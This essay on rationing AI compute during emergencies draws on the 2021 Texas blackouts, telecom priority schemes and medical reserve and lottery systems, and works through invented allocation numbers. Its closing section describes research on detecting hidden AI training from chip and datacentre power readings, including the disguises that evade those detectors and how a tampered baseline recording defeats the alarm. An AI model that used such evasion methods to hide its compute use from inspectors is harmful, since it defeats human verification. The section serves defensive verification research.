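The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. Early on 15 February 2021, power stations were failing in the cold faster than ERCOT could replace them. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a federal investigation, describes how the grid's operators responded. At 1:20 a.m. they ordered the first power cut, of 1,000 megawatts (MW). More power stations failed, and the operators soon had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of the remaining generation from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole grid. By 7 p.m. the cuts had reached 20,000 MW, and they continued for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such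 as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

ERCOT decided how much power to cut, and local utilities decided which customers lost it. The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021) reports that one large utility, Oncor, had to cut 8,000 MW, enough for 1.6 million homes. Oncor had planned to rotate the outages every 15 to 30 minutes so that nobody would be cold for long, but its chief executive, Allen Nye, said this "quickly became impossible".

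Rotation failed because the utilities had too few circuits left to rotate. They spared circuits that served hospitals and police stations, and had to reserve at least another quarter of the load for an automatic safety system that disconnects customers if the grid is about to collapse. As ERCOT ordered larger cuts, the utilities had to keep most of the remaining circuits off at the same time, and even disconnected some they had reserved for the safety system.

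### The form that gas companies missed

Many of the state's power stations burn gas, and much of the equipment that produces and moves the gas runs on electricity. Companies had electrified this equipment partly because power became cheaper after Texas deregulated its market. When a utility cut power to a gas field, it could also cut off fuel to the power stations it depended on.

A gas company could avoid this by filling in a form to register its sites as critical. Many companies didn't know the form existed, and others thought they didn't qualify. When the storm began, Oncor had 35 gas facilities on its list. During the week, the chair of the state's utility commission repeatedly phoned Nye about facilities missing from the list, and gas companies called him too. Nye told legislators that he didn't know where power stations bought their gas or how it reached them. By the end of the week,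 Oncor had added 168 more facilities. Each time a utility reconnected one, it had to cut the same amount of power somewhere else.

Registering did not always keep the power on either. CBS19, a local television station, reported that officials at one large gas processor had filled in the paperwork a decade earlier and believed they were on the list. The company lost power at five plants on the first morning.

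Texas had a separate priority list for gas, which put home heating first and power stations much lower. Days before the storm, an advisory group asked the state to move power stations up to second place. Giving homes gas first may not keep them warm during a power cut, because most gas furnaces need electricity to run their fans. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

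### How much the missing names mattered

The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that a missing form caused the blackout, although the chairman of the advisory group told legislators that Texas would have had only "minor disruptions" if the gas had kept flowing.

Across Texas and the neighbouring states that FERC and NERC studied, frozen equipment caused 44% of the failures at power stations, and problems with gas supply caused 27%. The weather also caused most of the fall in gas production, because wells froze and icy roads kept crews from reaching them. Loss of electricity, including from power lines brought down by the storm, accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the fall. Of the gas-fired units that had trouble getting fuel, 60% had failed or lost output before utilities began cutting off customers' power. FERC and NERC conclude that nobody knows how much of the gas shortage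 the deliberate power cuts caused.

TXOGA, the Texas oil and gas industry's association, reported a more dramatic difference between two fields. Production fell to 14% of normal in the field that lost power, but only to 67% in the one with far fewer power losses. The association had an interest in blaming the utilities, and the fields may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that keeping the power on helped.

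A complete list would therefore not have prevented the blackout, though it would probably have made it smaller or shorter. It would also have taken very little work, since the form was two pages long.

In June 2021, Texas passed a law that created a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain and required utilities to practise power cuts in summer and winter. According to FOX 4's *Texas regulators pass rule*, the state's oil and gas regulator then told gas companies that were ready to operate in an emergency to fill in the forms. The same law lets regulators designate a gas facility as critical only if it has prepared for bad weather. This condition is sensible because electricity sent to a frozen well is wasted. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *16 TX Admin Code § 3.65*, an energy emergency exists when the grid operator orders power cuts, or has issued a level 1 or 2 alert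 because it may have to.

The list now had many more names on it, so utilities needed a way to choose between them. Guidance from the Public Utility Commission of Texas suggests three tiers. Pipelines that feed power stations directly are at the top, along with the largest wells and processing plants, and the smallest wells are at the bottom. Utilities may depart from the tiers, and even a top-tier facility is not guaranteed power.

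Planners should likewise identify what each critical service depends on before they rank anyone for compute. Almost every company supplies a hospital with something, so the list of priority suppliers could grow as CISA's list of essential workers did. A supplier should qualify only if the critical service would fail without it during the emergency and no other supplier could replace it.

### Priority that follows the phone line

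The US government runs three priority schemes for communications, which together avoid several of the problems Texas had. Two of them are for phone calls. Kansas 911's *GETS Fact Sheet* (2019) describes the landline scheme, which had more than 375,000 users at 11,750 government bodies and critical infrastructure providers. Their calls go ahead of ordinary ones when the network is crowded, but the scheme does not cut off calls in progress or stop the public from using the network. Another scheme does the same for mobile phones.

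Much AI use could work this way. A chatbot usually answers a question in seconds or minutes, so a provider could give a hospital's request the next free place without interrupting anyone. The provider would need to take chips from a current user only if long jobs, such as training runs, were using them.

The third scheme, Telecommunications Service Priority, covers the repair and installation of lines. CISA's *Telecommunications Service Priority Overview* (2023) recommends it for all levels of government and for organisations in 16 critical sectors, including health care and energy. Repairs have five priority levels. The FCC, which regulates American telecommunications, explained in 2008 that police, fire and ambulance services qualify for level 3, while levels 1 and 2 include national security leaders and certain military lines. Phone companies restore lines outside the scheme only after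 those in all five levels.

A county ambulance service that wants priority for a phone line must certify what the line is for and find a federal agency to sponsor the request. According to CISA's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), issuing a code can take up to 30 days, and the phone company usually charges a setup fee and a monthly fee. The service must apply before the line fails and confirm every three years that it still needs priority. Requests for urgent new lines can be handled faster, but a senior official at the applicant's organisation must approve the cost and certify that the line is vital. This helps to discourage exaggeration, because the money comes from the official's own budget.

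Three details in CISA's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) Service Vendor Guide* (2025) would be worth copying for compute:

1. Each code belongs to one line, so a hospital cannot use it to get priority for its gift shop.
2. The phone company must pass the code to every subcontractor that carries part of the line. In Texas, nothing connected a power station's importance to the compressor that sent it gas.
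3. The lines that a phone company owns and needs to repair its network come before everything else, even level 1. For compute, the equivalent would be the systems that keep the data centres themselves running.

The best evidence on the calling schemes comes from Hurricane Michael in Florida in October 2018. CISA's *DHS Priority Telecommunications Services Help Calls Go Through During Hurricane Season* (2019) reports that 98.5% of more than 874 priority landline calls went through, as did 99.5% of more than 438 priority mobile calls. These are the agency's own figures, and they don't show how much priority helped because it gives no success rate for ordinary calls. Mobile priority is useless where the network is down, and some companies in the area were slow to restore theirs. But the agency processed 317 rush requests to activate mobile priority for the storm, so the scheme could accept people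 who had not signed up beforehand.

### When the grid cuts off the data centre

Data centres played a minor part in the 2021 Texas power cuts, but they now dominate plans for the state's grid. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that by June 2026 ERCOT was tracking requests to connect more than 438,000 MW of large new loads, nearly 90% of it for data centres. That is over six times the record winter demand ERCOT reached in the 2021 storm, though developers will probably never build much of the proposed load.

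The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) gives the state three ways to reduce the demand from large users in an emergency.

| Method | Who | When | Notice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cut | Users connected directly to high-voltage lines after 2025 | During power cuts | The utility consults the user if feasible | None specified |
| Order to use backup power or cut demand | New or expanded sites of 75 MW or more, with backup for at least half their needs | After ERCOT has used nearly all the help it can buy | "Reasonable notice" | None specified |
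| Voluntary cut | Users of 75 MW or more that offer to take part | When ERCOT expects an emergency | At least 24 hours | Set by competition |

The first method exempts critical gas facilities and critical industrial customers. Texas defines a critical industrial customer as one for which losing power would endanger life on its own premises. A data centre that runs ambulance dispatch for another city would not qualify, because the people in danger would be elsewhere. The law could therefore allow power cuts to data centres that critical services depend on, repeating the mistake made with gas facilities in 2021.

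In July 2026 the state's utility commission applied the law to a planned 260 MW AI data centre beside a wind farm. Utility Dive reports that the centre must be able to cut its entire power use within 30 minutes. ERCOT should give an hour's warning "when practicable", and the centre may not receive payment for the cut. The developer, Crusoe, and its customer argued that taking the whole site offline was disproportionate. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the site could hold around 130,000.

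Backup generators would reduce the disruption from a power cut. In January 2026, as a winter storm approached, the Energy Secretary let ERCOT order data centres to switch to their own generators as a last resort before or during power cuts. According to ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order* (2026), the order did not apply to generators at hospitals, emergency call centres, water plants and gas pipelines. A data centre can keep working through an order like this if it has enough fuel. Otherwise, it has to stop some jobs or move them.

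Half an hour is enough time to save a training run's progress, and to send a hospital's requests to another state if the same model is already running there. Cloud companies should therefore keep a spare copy of each critical service's model running outside the region, and grid operators should know which sites are running work that can't be moved.

### A hospital's AI supplier

In 2023 Epic, whose software holds the records of many American hospitals, began using OpenAI's models to draft doctors' replies to patients. Microsoft runs the models on its cloud. Because hospitals buy the service from Epic, which is itself Microsoft's customer, the people who run the chips may see only a large software company sending many requests.

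Not all of this work is critical. If the drafts stop, doctors can write their own replies. They can also write up their own notes from appointments, which many hospitals use AI tools to do. Some emergency call centres use AI assistants to answer non-emergency calls. If those assistants failed, the calls would go to the people who also answer the urgent ones, which could be serious on a busy night. Banks also use commercial models, often to search documents or answer customers, but most of those tasks could wait a day.

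Providers have already had sudden shortages of compute. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed for many users for much of the day after a routine update disconnected a large number of the company's chips from the network. A provider's public account of an outage normally covers its timing, cause and error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether a failed request came from a student or a hospital, and the provider may not know either.

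Two software failures, neither caused by a shortage of AI chips, show that critical services can depend on commercial suppliers that few of their users have thought about. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed millions of computers. Hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency lines stopped working. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia kept customers of several British banks out of their accounts.

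A label like the phone companies' would help here. A hospital could get a code for its dispatch or medication-checking system, and each supplier would have to attach the code to the requests it passes on. Epic's requests to draft messages would carry no code and would wait with other uncoded requests. Auditors would need to check samples of coded requests, since a software company could attach a hospital's code to other work. Hospitals would also need to ask their suppliers which companies those suppliers depend on, which many hospitals have probably never done.

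### How providers ration now

AI and cloud companies already decide every day whose work runs first, mostly through prices and contracts.

| Method | How it works | Who loses first in a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | The provider caps each customer's requests per minute, day or week | Heavy users, whatever they are doing |
| Reserved capacity | The customer pays for a fixed amount, even if it goes unused | Customers who reserved nothing |
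| Interruptible service | The customer pays less, and the provider may delay or stop the job | Customers who chose the discount |
| Paid priority | The customer pays more for faster answers | Customers on the standard price |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both charged half price for batches of requests that can take up to 24 hours, and Amazon rents out spare servers at a steep discount, provided it can take them back with two minutes' warning. These customers have agreed in advance to wait or be interrupted, so an emergency plan should normally start by reallocating the chips they use.

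Pipeline companies in Texas and the neighbouring states generally promised firm delivery to customers who had paid for it, and many said they kept that promise. But only 29% of the gas-fired units that failed had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport. The owners of the rest saved money in normal years by buying interruptible gas, and nobody had made them consider what would happen to the homes they supplied. A hospital's software supplier could make the same choice by running a medication checker on a discounted, interruptible computing service without the hospital knowing. Suppliers of critical services should have to disclose to their customers whether they buy firm or interruptible capacity.

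### Should the highest bidder go first?

Economists would point out that high prices in a shortage give companies a reason to postpone work that doesn't matter, and that a company usually knows better than any official how much it would lose by waiting. Prices also adjust within minutes, without a committee, and reward anyone who can bring spare chips into use. Officials who ranked every commercial job would be slow and would face the kind of lobbying that vaccine planners did.

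But what people will pay also depends on how much money they have. FERC and NERC cite an estimate by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that each megawatt-hour of lost electricity costs businesses $6,733 and households $117.60. On those figures, a utility that wanted to minimise losses would cut about 57 megawatt-hours from households rather than one from businesses. Yet people died at home in the cold, and FERC and NERC rightly add that such calculations cannot accurately value the lives lost.

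High prices also cannot create supply that is physically unavailable. Gas prices rose by more than 700% during the storm, and power stations still could not get enough gas. In an AI emergency, new chips could not arrive in time either, so multiplying the price of compute overnight would mostly affect who got the existing chips. A provider might even profit from being short of capacity.

Prices are more useful for deciding who gives up chips than who gets them. An officer who needed 10,000 chips for critical services could ask commercial customers how much they would charge to pause for a day and accept the lowest offers, much as Texas does in its voluntary scheme. An advertising company with flexible work would probably ask for less than a firm with a deadline. A struggling company might sell computing time it badly needs, but at least it would have the choice. The officer would have to collect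 the offers in advance, because customers who know the provider is desperate will raise their prices.

### What displaced customers are owed

Some customers will lose service without having agreed to it. The Defense Production Act gives no compensation to those who lose it because of a rated order. A cloud company that rations on its own initiative must still honour its contracts, but these usually promise very little. For example, Amazon's standard terms for rented servers have offered a credit of 30% of the month's bill after a full-day outage. A clinic that pays $2,000 a month would get $600 off, however much money it lost because of the outage.

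Compensation would be fairer if it depended on what each customer had bought. Customers on interruptible service have already received a discount, so they are owed nothing more. Customers with reserved capacity paid for guaranteed access, so they should get a refund and a payment for proven losses up to a limit. The hospital that receives the chips may be unable to afford this, so the government should pay when it orders the reallocation. If an AI company's model caused the emergency, that company should pay.

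Advance notice may help commercial customers more than money would. With an hour's warning, a delivery company can print its routes and a call centre can bring in extra staff, rather than first hearing about the problem from their own customers. Some cyberattacks will leave no time for a warning, but a provider can always tell customers how long a cut should last and when it will next review the decision.

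Commercial customers should also keep a minimum service where possible. Suppose a provider loses 30% of its capacity, and critical services normally use 10%. If critical services keep their full amount, the provider can either give all other customers two-thirds of their usual amount or cut off a third of them completely. An equal reduction lets each customer drop its own least important work, which it can identify much better than the provider can. Texas utilities mostly had to switch off whole circuits, but a cloud company can reduce each account separately or answer requests with a smaller model that needs fewer chips.

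Giving everyone a minimum amount of compute also protects critical services that are missing from the list. A small ambulance service whose supplier never applied for a code would slow down, but it would still have some compute while it phoned to ask for priority.

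## One compute shortage divided under four rules

Officials who agree about which work matters most can still divide compute very differently, depending on the rule they use. Suppose the four groups ask for twice as much compute as there is. Under four plausible rules, safety research gets between a third and four-fifths of its request, and commercial customers get between nothing and half of theirs. Sorting the work by urgency, instead of by who asks for it, may matter more than the choice of rule. But officials would need to know what the chips are being used for, and current methods are much better at detecting secret training than at confirming that a job is urgent.

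### How compute differs from a ventilator

Chips are easier to share than ventilators, and many computing jobs can pause and resume. If two teams each want a whole cluster for 12 hours, they can take turns and both finish within a day. But an officer cannot always divide compute freely, because a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A dispatch system that needs eight chips may not work at all on seven.

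One claimant's work can also change what the others need. If a team repairs shared software, hospitals may ask for less compute the next day, so an officer should divide the compute again as requests change.

Ventilator plans have no checks against secretly diverting a machine to another use, and never needed any, because a nurse can see which patient is on a ventilator. But a company that receives chips to search hospital software could switch them to training its next product within minutes, and nobody outside the company would notice.

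### Setting units aside for each group

Under strict tiers, the top-ranked group has first claim on every ventilator. Planners in New York and Minnesota rejected priority for health workers partly because they feared that health workers would use all the machines. In *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020) argue that this problem comes from using a single ranking for the whole supply, and they propose a reserve system instead.

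In a reserve system, planners split the supply into categories, decide how many units each contains, and rank claimants separately for each. One category is usually open to everyone. Pathak and colleagues set three basic requirements. Only eligible claimants may receive a category's units, no unit may stay idle while a claimant eligible for it goes without, and each category's units must go to the highest-ranked claimants who still need one.

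Planners must also decide which category to fill first, a choice that is easy to overlook. *Reserve system design for allocation of scarce medical resources in a pandemic* (Pathak, Persad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 100 intensive-care beds, 80 essential medical staff who need one, and 120 other patients. The hospital ranks patients by how much they would benefit, and the two groups have the same spread of scores.

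| Rule | Beds for essential staff | Beds for others |
|---|---|---|
| No priority for staff | 40 | 60 |
| 20 beds reserved for staff, filled first | 40 | 60 |
| 20 beds reserved for staff, filled last | 52 | 48 |
| All staff before anyone else | 80 | 20 |

If the hospital fills the reserved beds first, they go to the 20 staff with the highest scores, who would have got a bed anyway. The remaining staff have lower scores and win only 20 of the 80 open beds, so staff get 40 beds in total, the same as with no reserve. If the hospital fills the open beds first, staff win 32 of them on their scores and then get the 20 reserved beds. That gives them 52 beds, 12 more than with no reserve.

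A reserve that is filled first guarantees its group a minimum amount of compute, while one filled last adds to what the group gets from the open category. Pathak and colleagues proved that members of a group never lose by having their reserve filled later, provided that all the categories start from a common ranking, nobody can benefit from more than one reserve, and there are at most five categories. A plan with an open category and one reserve for each of the four groups that want compute would have five categories, the most the proof covers.

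More than a dozen American states and local authorities used reserves early in the COVID-19 vaccine campaign. Massachusetts set aside 20% of its doses for hard-hit areas, on top of their ordinary share. Pennsylvania guaranteed health workers outside hospital systems at least 10% of each provider's doses. Tennessee planned a 10% reserve for vulnerable counties in October 2020 and halved it in December. A reserve's size is easy to adjust, which helps people who disagree reach a compromise. It also makes a reserve easy to shrink when its beneficiaries have little influence.

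Hospitals also used reserves for treatments. *A Novel Approach to Equitable Distribution of Scarce Therapeutics* (Rubin, Dryden-Peterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Mass General Brigham hospital group gave socially vulnerable patients priority for 20% of its antibody infusion appointments, with a lottery to break ties. Rubin and colleagues found that this raised the socially vulnerable share to 25.3%, compared with 17.6% under a pure lottery.

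### A lottery with unequal odds

Reserves divide a supply between groups, but somebody still has to choose who gets it within each group. Hospitals have rarely used lotteries to make that choice. *Lottery or Triage* mentions Oregon's use of a lottery for access to Medicaid as an unusual case.

UPMC, the Pittsburgh hospital group, held a lottery in the winter of 2021–22 for a drug that protected people against COVID-19 if their immune systems responded poorly to vaccines. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023) report in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* that UPMC had 450 courses and more than 200,000 patients who might have qualified. It therefore limited the first draw to the 10,834 at highest risk. Staff found them by searching medical records, because waiting for patients or their doctors to ask would have favoured the well connected.

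Everyone in this group had one entry, except the 1,800 people who lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, who had two. About 7.3% of the people with two entries won a course, compared with 3.5% of the others. People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods made up 16.6% of the group and won 29.1% of the courses. The team that ran the draw did not know who the patients were, and two of its members watched to make sure the draw followed the rules.

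The draw went well, but only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined, staff could not reach 86, and 46 turned out to be ineligible, for example because they had recently caught COVID-19. The remaining 12 accepted but did not get an injection. Three of the 41 Black winners received the drug, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. Giving a group better odds is therefore not enough if its members are harder to reach or have less reason to trust the offer.

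A compute lottery would be useful mainly for jobs that an officer can't divide. Suppose 25 similar hospitals each need 10 units to run a system at all, and only 180 units are available. Giving every hospital 7.2 units might help none of them, while a lottery would let 18 keep working. Hospitals with no way to do the work by hand could get two entries. Since some winners will not be ready, the officer should draw all 25 hospitals in order and move down the list as soon as one fails to use its chips.

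### Six hundred units for 1,200 units of work

The following numbers are invented. An attack has cut the compute supply to 600 units, where a unit could be 100 chips. Defensive security asks for 300, critical services for 250, safety research for 150 and commercial customers for 500.

| Group | Request | Strict tiers | Equal proportional cuts | Reserved shares | Weighted benefit (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
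| Defensive security | 300 | 300 | 150 | 210 | 213 |
| Critical services | 250 | 250 | 125 | 180 | 213 |
| Safety research | 150 | 50 | 75 | 60 | 120 |
| Commercial customers | 500 | 0 | 250 | 90 | 53 |
| Left open | | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

**Strict tiers** serve the groups in the order listed in the table. Security and critical services together get 550 units, safety research gets the remaining 50, and commercial customers get nothing. The order matters a lot for groups near the cut-off. If officials put safety research ahead of critical services, it would get its full 150 units and critical services would lose 100.

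**Equal proportional cuts** are the easiest to calculate. The supply is half of the total request, so everybody gets half of what they asked for. The rule gives the most compute to whoever asks for the most, in this case commercial customers, so it is less neutral than it looks.

**Reserved shares** give 35% of the supply to security, 30% to critical services, 10% to safety research and 15% to commercial customers, which leaves 60 units unassigned. If the officer gives these to the highest tier with unmet requests, security ends up with 270 units. If the officer divides them in proportion to unmet requests, commercial customers get 37 of the 60 because their unmet requests are the largest. The officer could also hold the 60 units for late claims.

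As with the hospital beds, the result depends on which units the officer fills first. If the officer ranks all the jobs by urgency and fills the open units first, the most urgent security jobs may take all of them, and security can still fill its 210 reserved units with other jobs. If the officer fills the reserved units first, the most urgent security jobs use security's own units, and the open units go to the most urgent remaining jobs from any group.

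Under **weighted benefit**, officials divide compute to do the most good in total. They give each group a weight and assume that the group's benefit equals its weight times the square root of its compute, so four times as much compute does only twice as much good. Gan's model of safety compute uses a square root in a similar way. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes the underlying principle as giving a resource to those who would gain the most from it.

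Suppose security and critical services have weights of 4, safety research 3 and commercial customers 2. The calculation has four steps:

1. If a group with weight *w* already has *x* units, one more unit adds a benefit of about *w* / (2√*x*).
2. In the best division, one more unit would do equal good in every group. Otherwise the officer could do better by moving a unit. The square root of each group's compute must therefore be proportional to its weight, so its compute must be proportional to the weight squared.
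3. The squared weights are 16, 16, 9 and 4, which add up to 45. Dividing 600 units by 45 gives 13⅓.
4. Multiplying 13⅓ by each squared weight gives about 213, 213, 120 and 53 units. None of these exceeds what the group asked for, so the calculation is finished.

Suppose officials think safety research can wait and cut its weight from 3 to 1. The squares now add up to 37, and the formula would give critical services about 259 units. They asked for only 250, so the officer gives them 250 and divides the other 350 among security, commercial customers and safety research in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1. Security gets about 267 units, commercial customers 67 and safety research 17. Because the formula squares the weights, cutting safety research's weight by two-thirds cuts its compute by 86%.

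Nobody can measure these weights, so people can end up arguing about a number when they really disagree about values. The shape of the curve is also a guess. If benefits grew with the logarithm of compute instead of its square root, compute would be divided in proportion to the weights themselves, and commercial customers would get 92 units instead of 53.

The four divisions look very different but do about equally well by the fourth rule's own measure. With the original weights, the weighted division scores 164, strict tiers 154 and equal cuts 151. Reserved shares score between 159 and 163, depending on which group gets the open units. The worst rule is only 8% behind the best, much as the order of vaccination often mattered less than people expected. If officials are unsure of their weights, they may as well choose a rule that claimants understand and accept. But a rule can have a fairly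 good total and still be disastrous for one group. Strict tiers, for example, give nothing to 500 units of commercial work.

The square root also poorly describes a service that fails below some minimum. With 72% of the chips they asked for, critical services might run a little slowly, or more than a quarter of them might stop. One remedy is to serve the most urgent work in full before dividing the remaining chips. *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) models a vaccine rule of this kind, which serves everyone in the top tier and then sets aside 20% of the remaining doses for disadvantaged areas.

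Suppose 100 of the 250 units that critical services asked for would run systems that staff could not replace by hand. If the officer provides those first and divides the other 500 units by the same percentages as before, critical services get another 150, which meets their full request. If the first 100 units count towards their original share, they still get only 180 in total, but the most dangerous failures don't happen. The plan has to specify which method to use, because critical services get 70 more units under the first.

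### A hidden hospital and an exaggerated claim

All the rules above depend on accurate requests. Suppose 60 of the 500 commercial units actually support hospitals through software companies, a dependency like the ones Texas utilities missed. Suppose separately that security still needs 300 units but asks for 400. The table's middle column is based on cuts falling evenly on all commercial work.

| Rule | Hidden hospital work that continues, out of 60 units | Effect of security's exaggeration |
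|---|---|---|
| Strict tiers | 0 | Security gets 400, critical services lose 50 and safety research loses its last 50 |
| Equal cuts | 30 | Security gets 185 instead of 150, and everyone else loses about 8% |
| Reserved shares | 11 | Security's share stays at 210, though it may win more of the open units |
| Weighted benefit | 6 | None, because security was already getting less than it needed |

Strict tiers do worst on both counts, because they reward exaggeration in full and give nothing to anyone whom officials have wrongly put at the bottom. Even if officials discovered the hospital work and moved the 60 units to critical services, that group would need 310 units but could get only 300, and safety research would get nothing.

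Equal cuts protect the hidden hospital work best, and software companies could protect it better than the table suggests. A company that receives half its usual compute can keep its hospital jobs running in full if they make up no more than half of its work. The limit is 18% under reserved shares and about 11% under weighted benefit. Under reserved shares, however, if the officer has held back the 60 open units, they can cover the hospital work once somebody reports it.

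Inflating a request does little under weighted benefit, but claimants can exaggerate their case for a higher weight instead. If security persuaded officials to raise its weight from 4 to 5, it would get 278 units instead of 213. The size of a group's need also has no effect on its share unless the group asks for less than it would otherwise receive. After the hospital work moved to critical services, critical services would still get 213 units, now for 310 units of work, unless officials raised their weight.

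An officer can limit exaggeration by relying on facts that claimants do not control. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* compares how 33 American states distributed a scarce COVID-19 drug. Some sent it to hospitals on request, while others used measures such as the number of hospitalized COVID-19 patients. Such measures seem harder to manipulate than requests.

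Das describes research on how later audits can encourage claimants to tell the truth when an officer has to rely on their reports. Audits only deter exaggeration if the penalty matters, so a company caught exaggerating could lose its priority for the rest of the emergency. Watching for idle chips would not be enough, since security could easily keep 100 unnecessary units busy by rescanning the same code.

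### Ranking tasks instead of organisations

The rules treat each group as though all its work were equally urgent. The next table splits the same 1,200 units by task, again with invented numbers.

| Group | Urgent work | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive security | 180 units to find and repair flaws in software that others run | 120 for companies scanning their own code |
| Critical services | 100 for systems with no manual fallback | 150 for systems that staff could replace for a few days |
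| Safety research | 50 for tests that officials need for a decision this week | 100 for longer-term research |
| Commercial customers | 60 to support hospitals | 440 for everything else |

The urgent work needs only 390 units, so the officer can run all of it and still have 210 units for the rest. If every other job received the same share of its request, each would get about 26%. Ranking whole groups in strict tiers would instead let companies scan their own code while the software supporting hospitals stopped. Ranking tasks resolves most of the dilemma, although the shortage looked severe when four organisations each presented a single total.

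The dilemma would return if the supply were smaller, if more work were urgent, or if too many claimants called their work urgent. In this example, the urgent tier would exceed the supply once claimants had passed off just over a quarter of the other work as urgent. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) models reserve systems in which claimants must present evidence for each label they want. It assumes that an additional label never reduces a claimant's chance of being served. If so, a company has an incentive to collect as many labels as possible, and officials need to ask for good evidence before granting any.

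Ranking tasks also takes time, and in the first hour the officer may know little more than which organisations want compute and how much. Reserved shares could divide the compute temporarily while engineers in each group sort its jobs. This would also limit the damage from bad sorting, since a security company that exaggerated the urgency of its scans would mostly displace other security work. But an urgent job in a small share might wait while a trivial one in a large share runs, so the officer would need the power to move units between groups after the first day.

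### Checking what the chips are doing

Even a perfect ranking fails if claimants use their chips for something other than their stated purpose. A company can alter both its own records and the software readings from its chips, so neither is strong evidence of how it uses them. Researchers have therefore started to identify what chips are doing from the electricity they use.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded it training and running 17 AI models and doing 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of current readings, their classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model, because this step briefly changes the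 chip's power draw.

They then tried to disguise training. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small updates to part of a model with ordinary inference. A classifier that had not seen this trick caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a test for the brief fall in power raised that to at least 98%. The disguises they tested slowed training by 28% to 69%, so using them would take more computing time as well as being risky.

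In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the chip's supply current while it runs the declared workload, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. On one H200, the method caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This suits an emergency, because an officer would care less about identifying the forbidden job than about noticing that the chip had stopped running the declared one.

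The system's weak point is the original recording. If the inspector forgets to include a declared task, the system usually raises constant alarms, so somebody will notice. But an operator who trains a model during the recording can make the system miss later training. In one test, Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, and the system then completely missed one form of hidden training. Inspectors should make these recordings before an emergency and under close supervision.

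Putting a probe on every chip in a large data centre would be slow and intrusive. Detailed readings could also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that use physical signals to recover a model's design or users' text. A power meter on the whole building would avoid much of this. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter designed to detect the roughly once-a-second rhythm of many chips training together. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, an operator using this disguise needed roughly two to four times as much compute to train a model equally well. These results come from simulated power readings, and other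 work with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm.

Inspectors could combine such readings with accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes data centres that keep a register of what their chips do and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. In the invented shortage, 600 units provide 14,400 unit-hours a day. If inspectors could confirm the use of 14,000, a cheat could have misused at most 400. The same report suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that operators can still use them to answer users' questions but cannot easily combine them for a large training run.

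These methods would be very useful for checking that a lab had paused its training, which would free the most compute, but much less useful for checking how customers use that compute. A hospital's dispatch system and an advertising chatbot both run inference, and these experiments don't show that an officer could tell from power readings which one matters. The officer would still need spot checks and phone calls.
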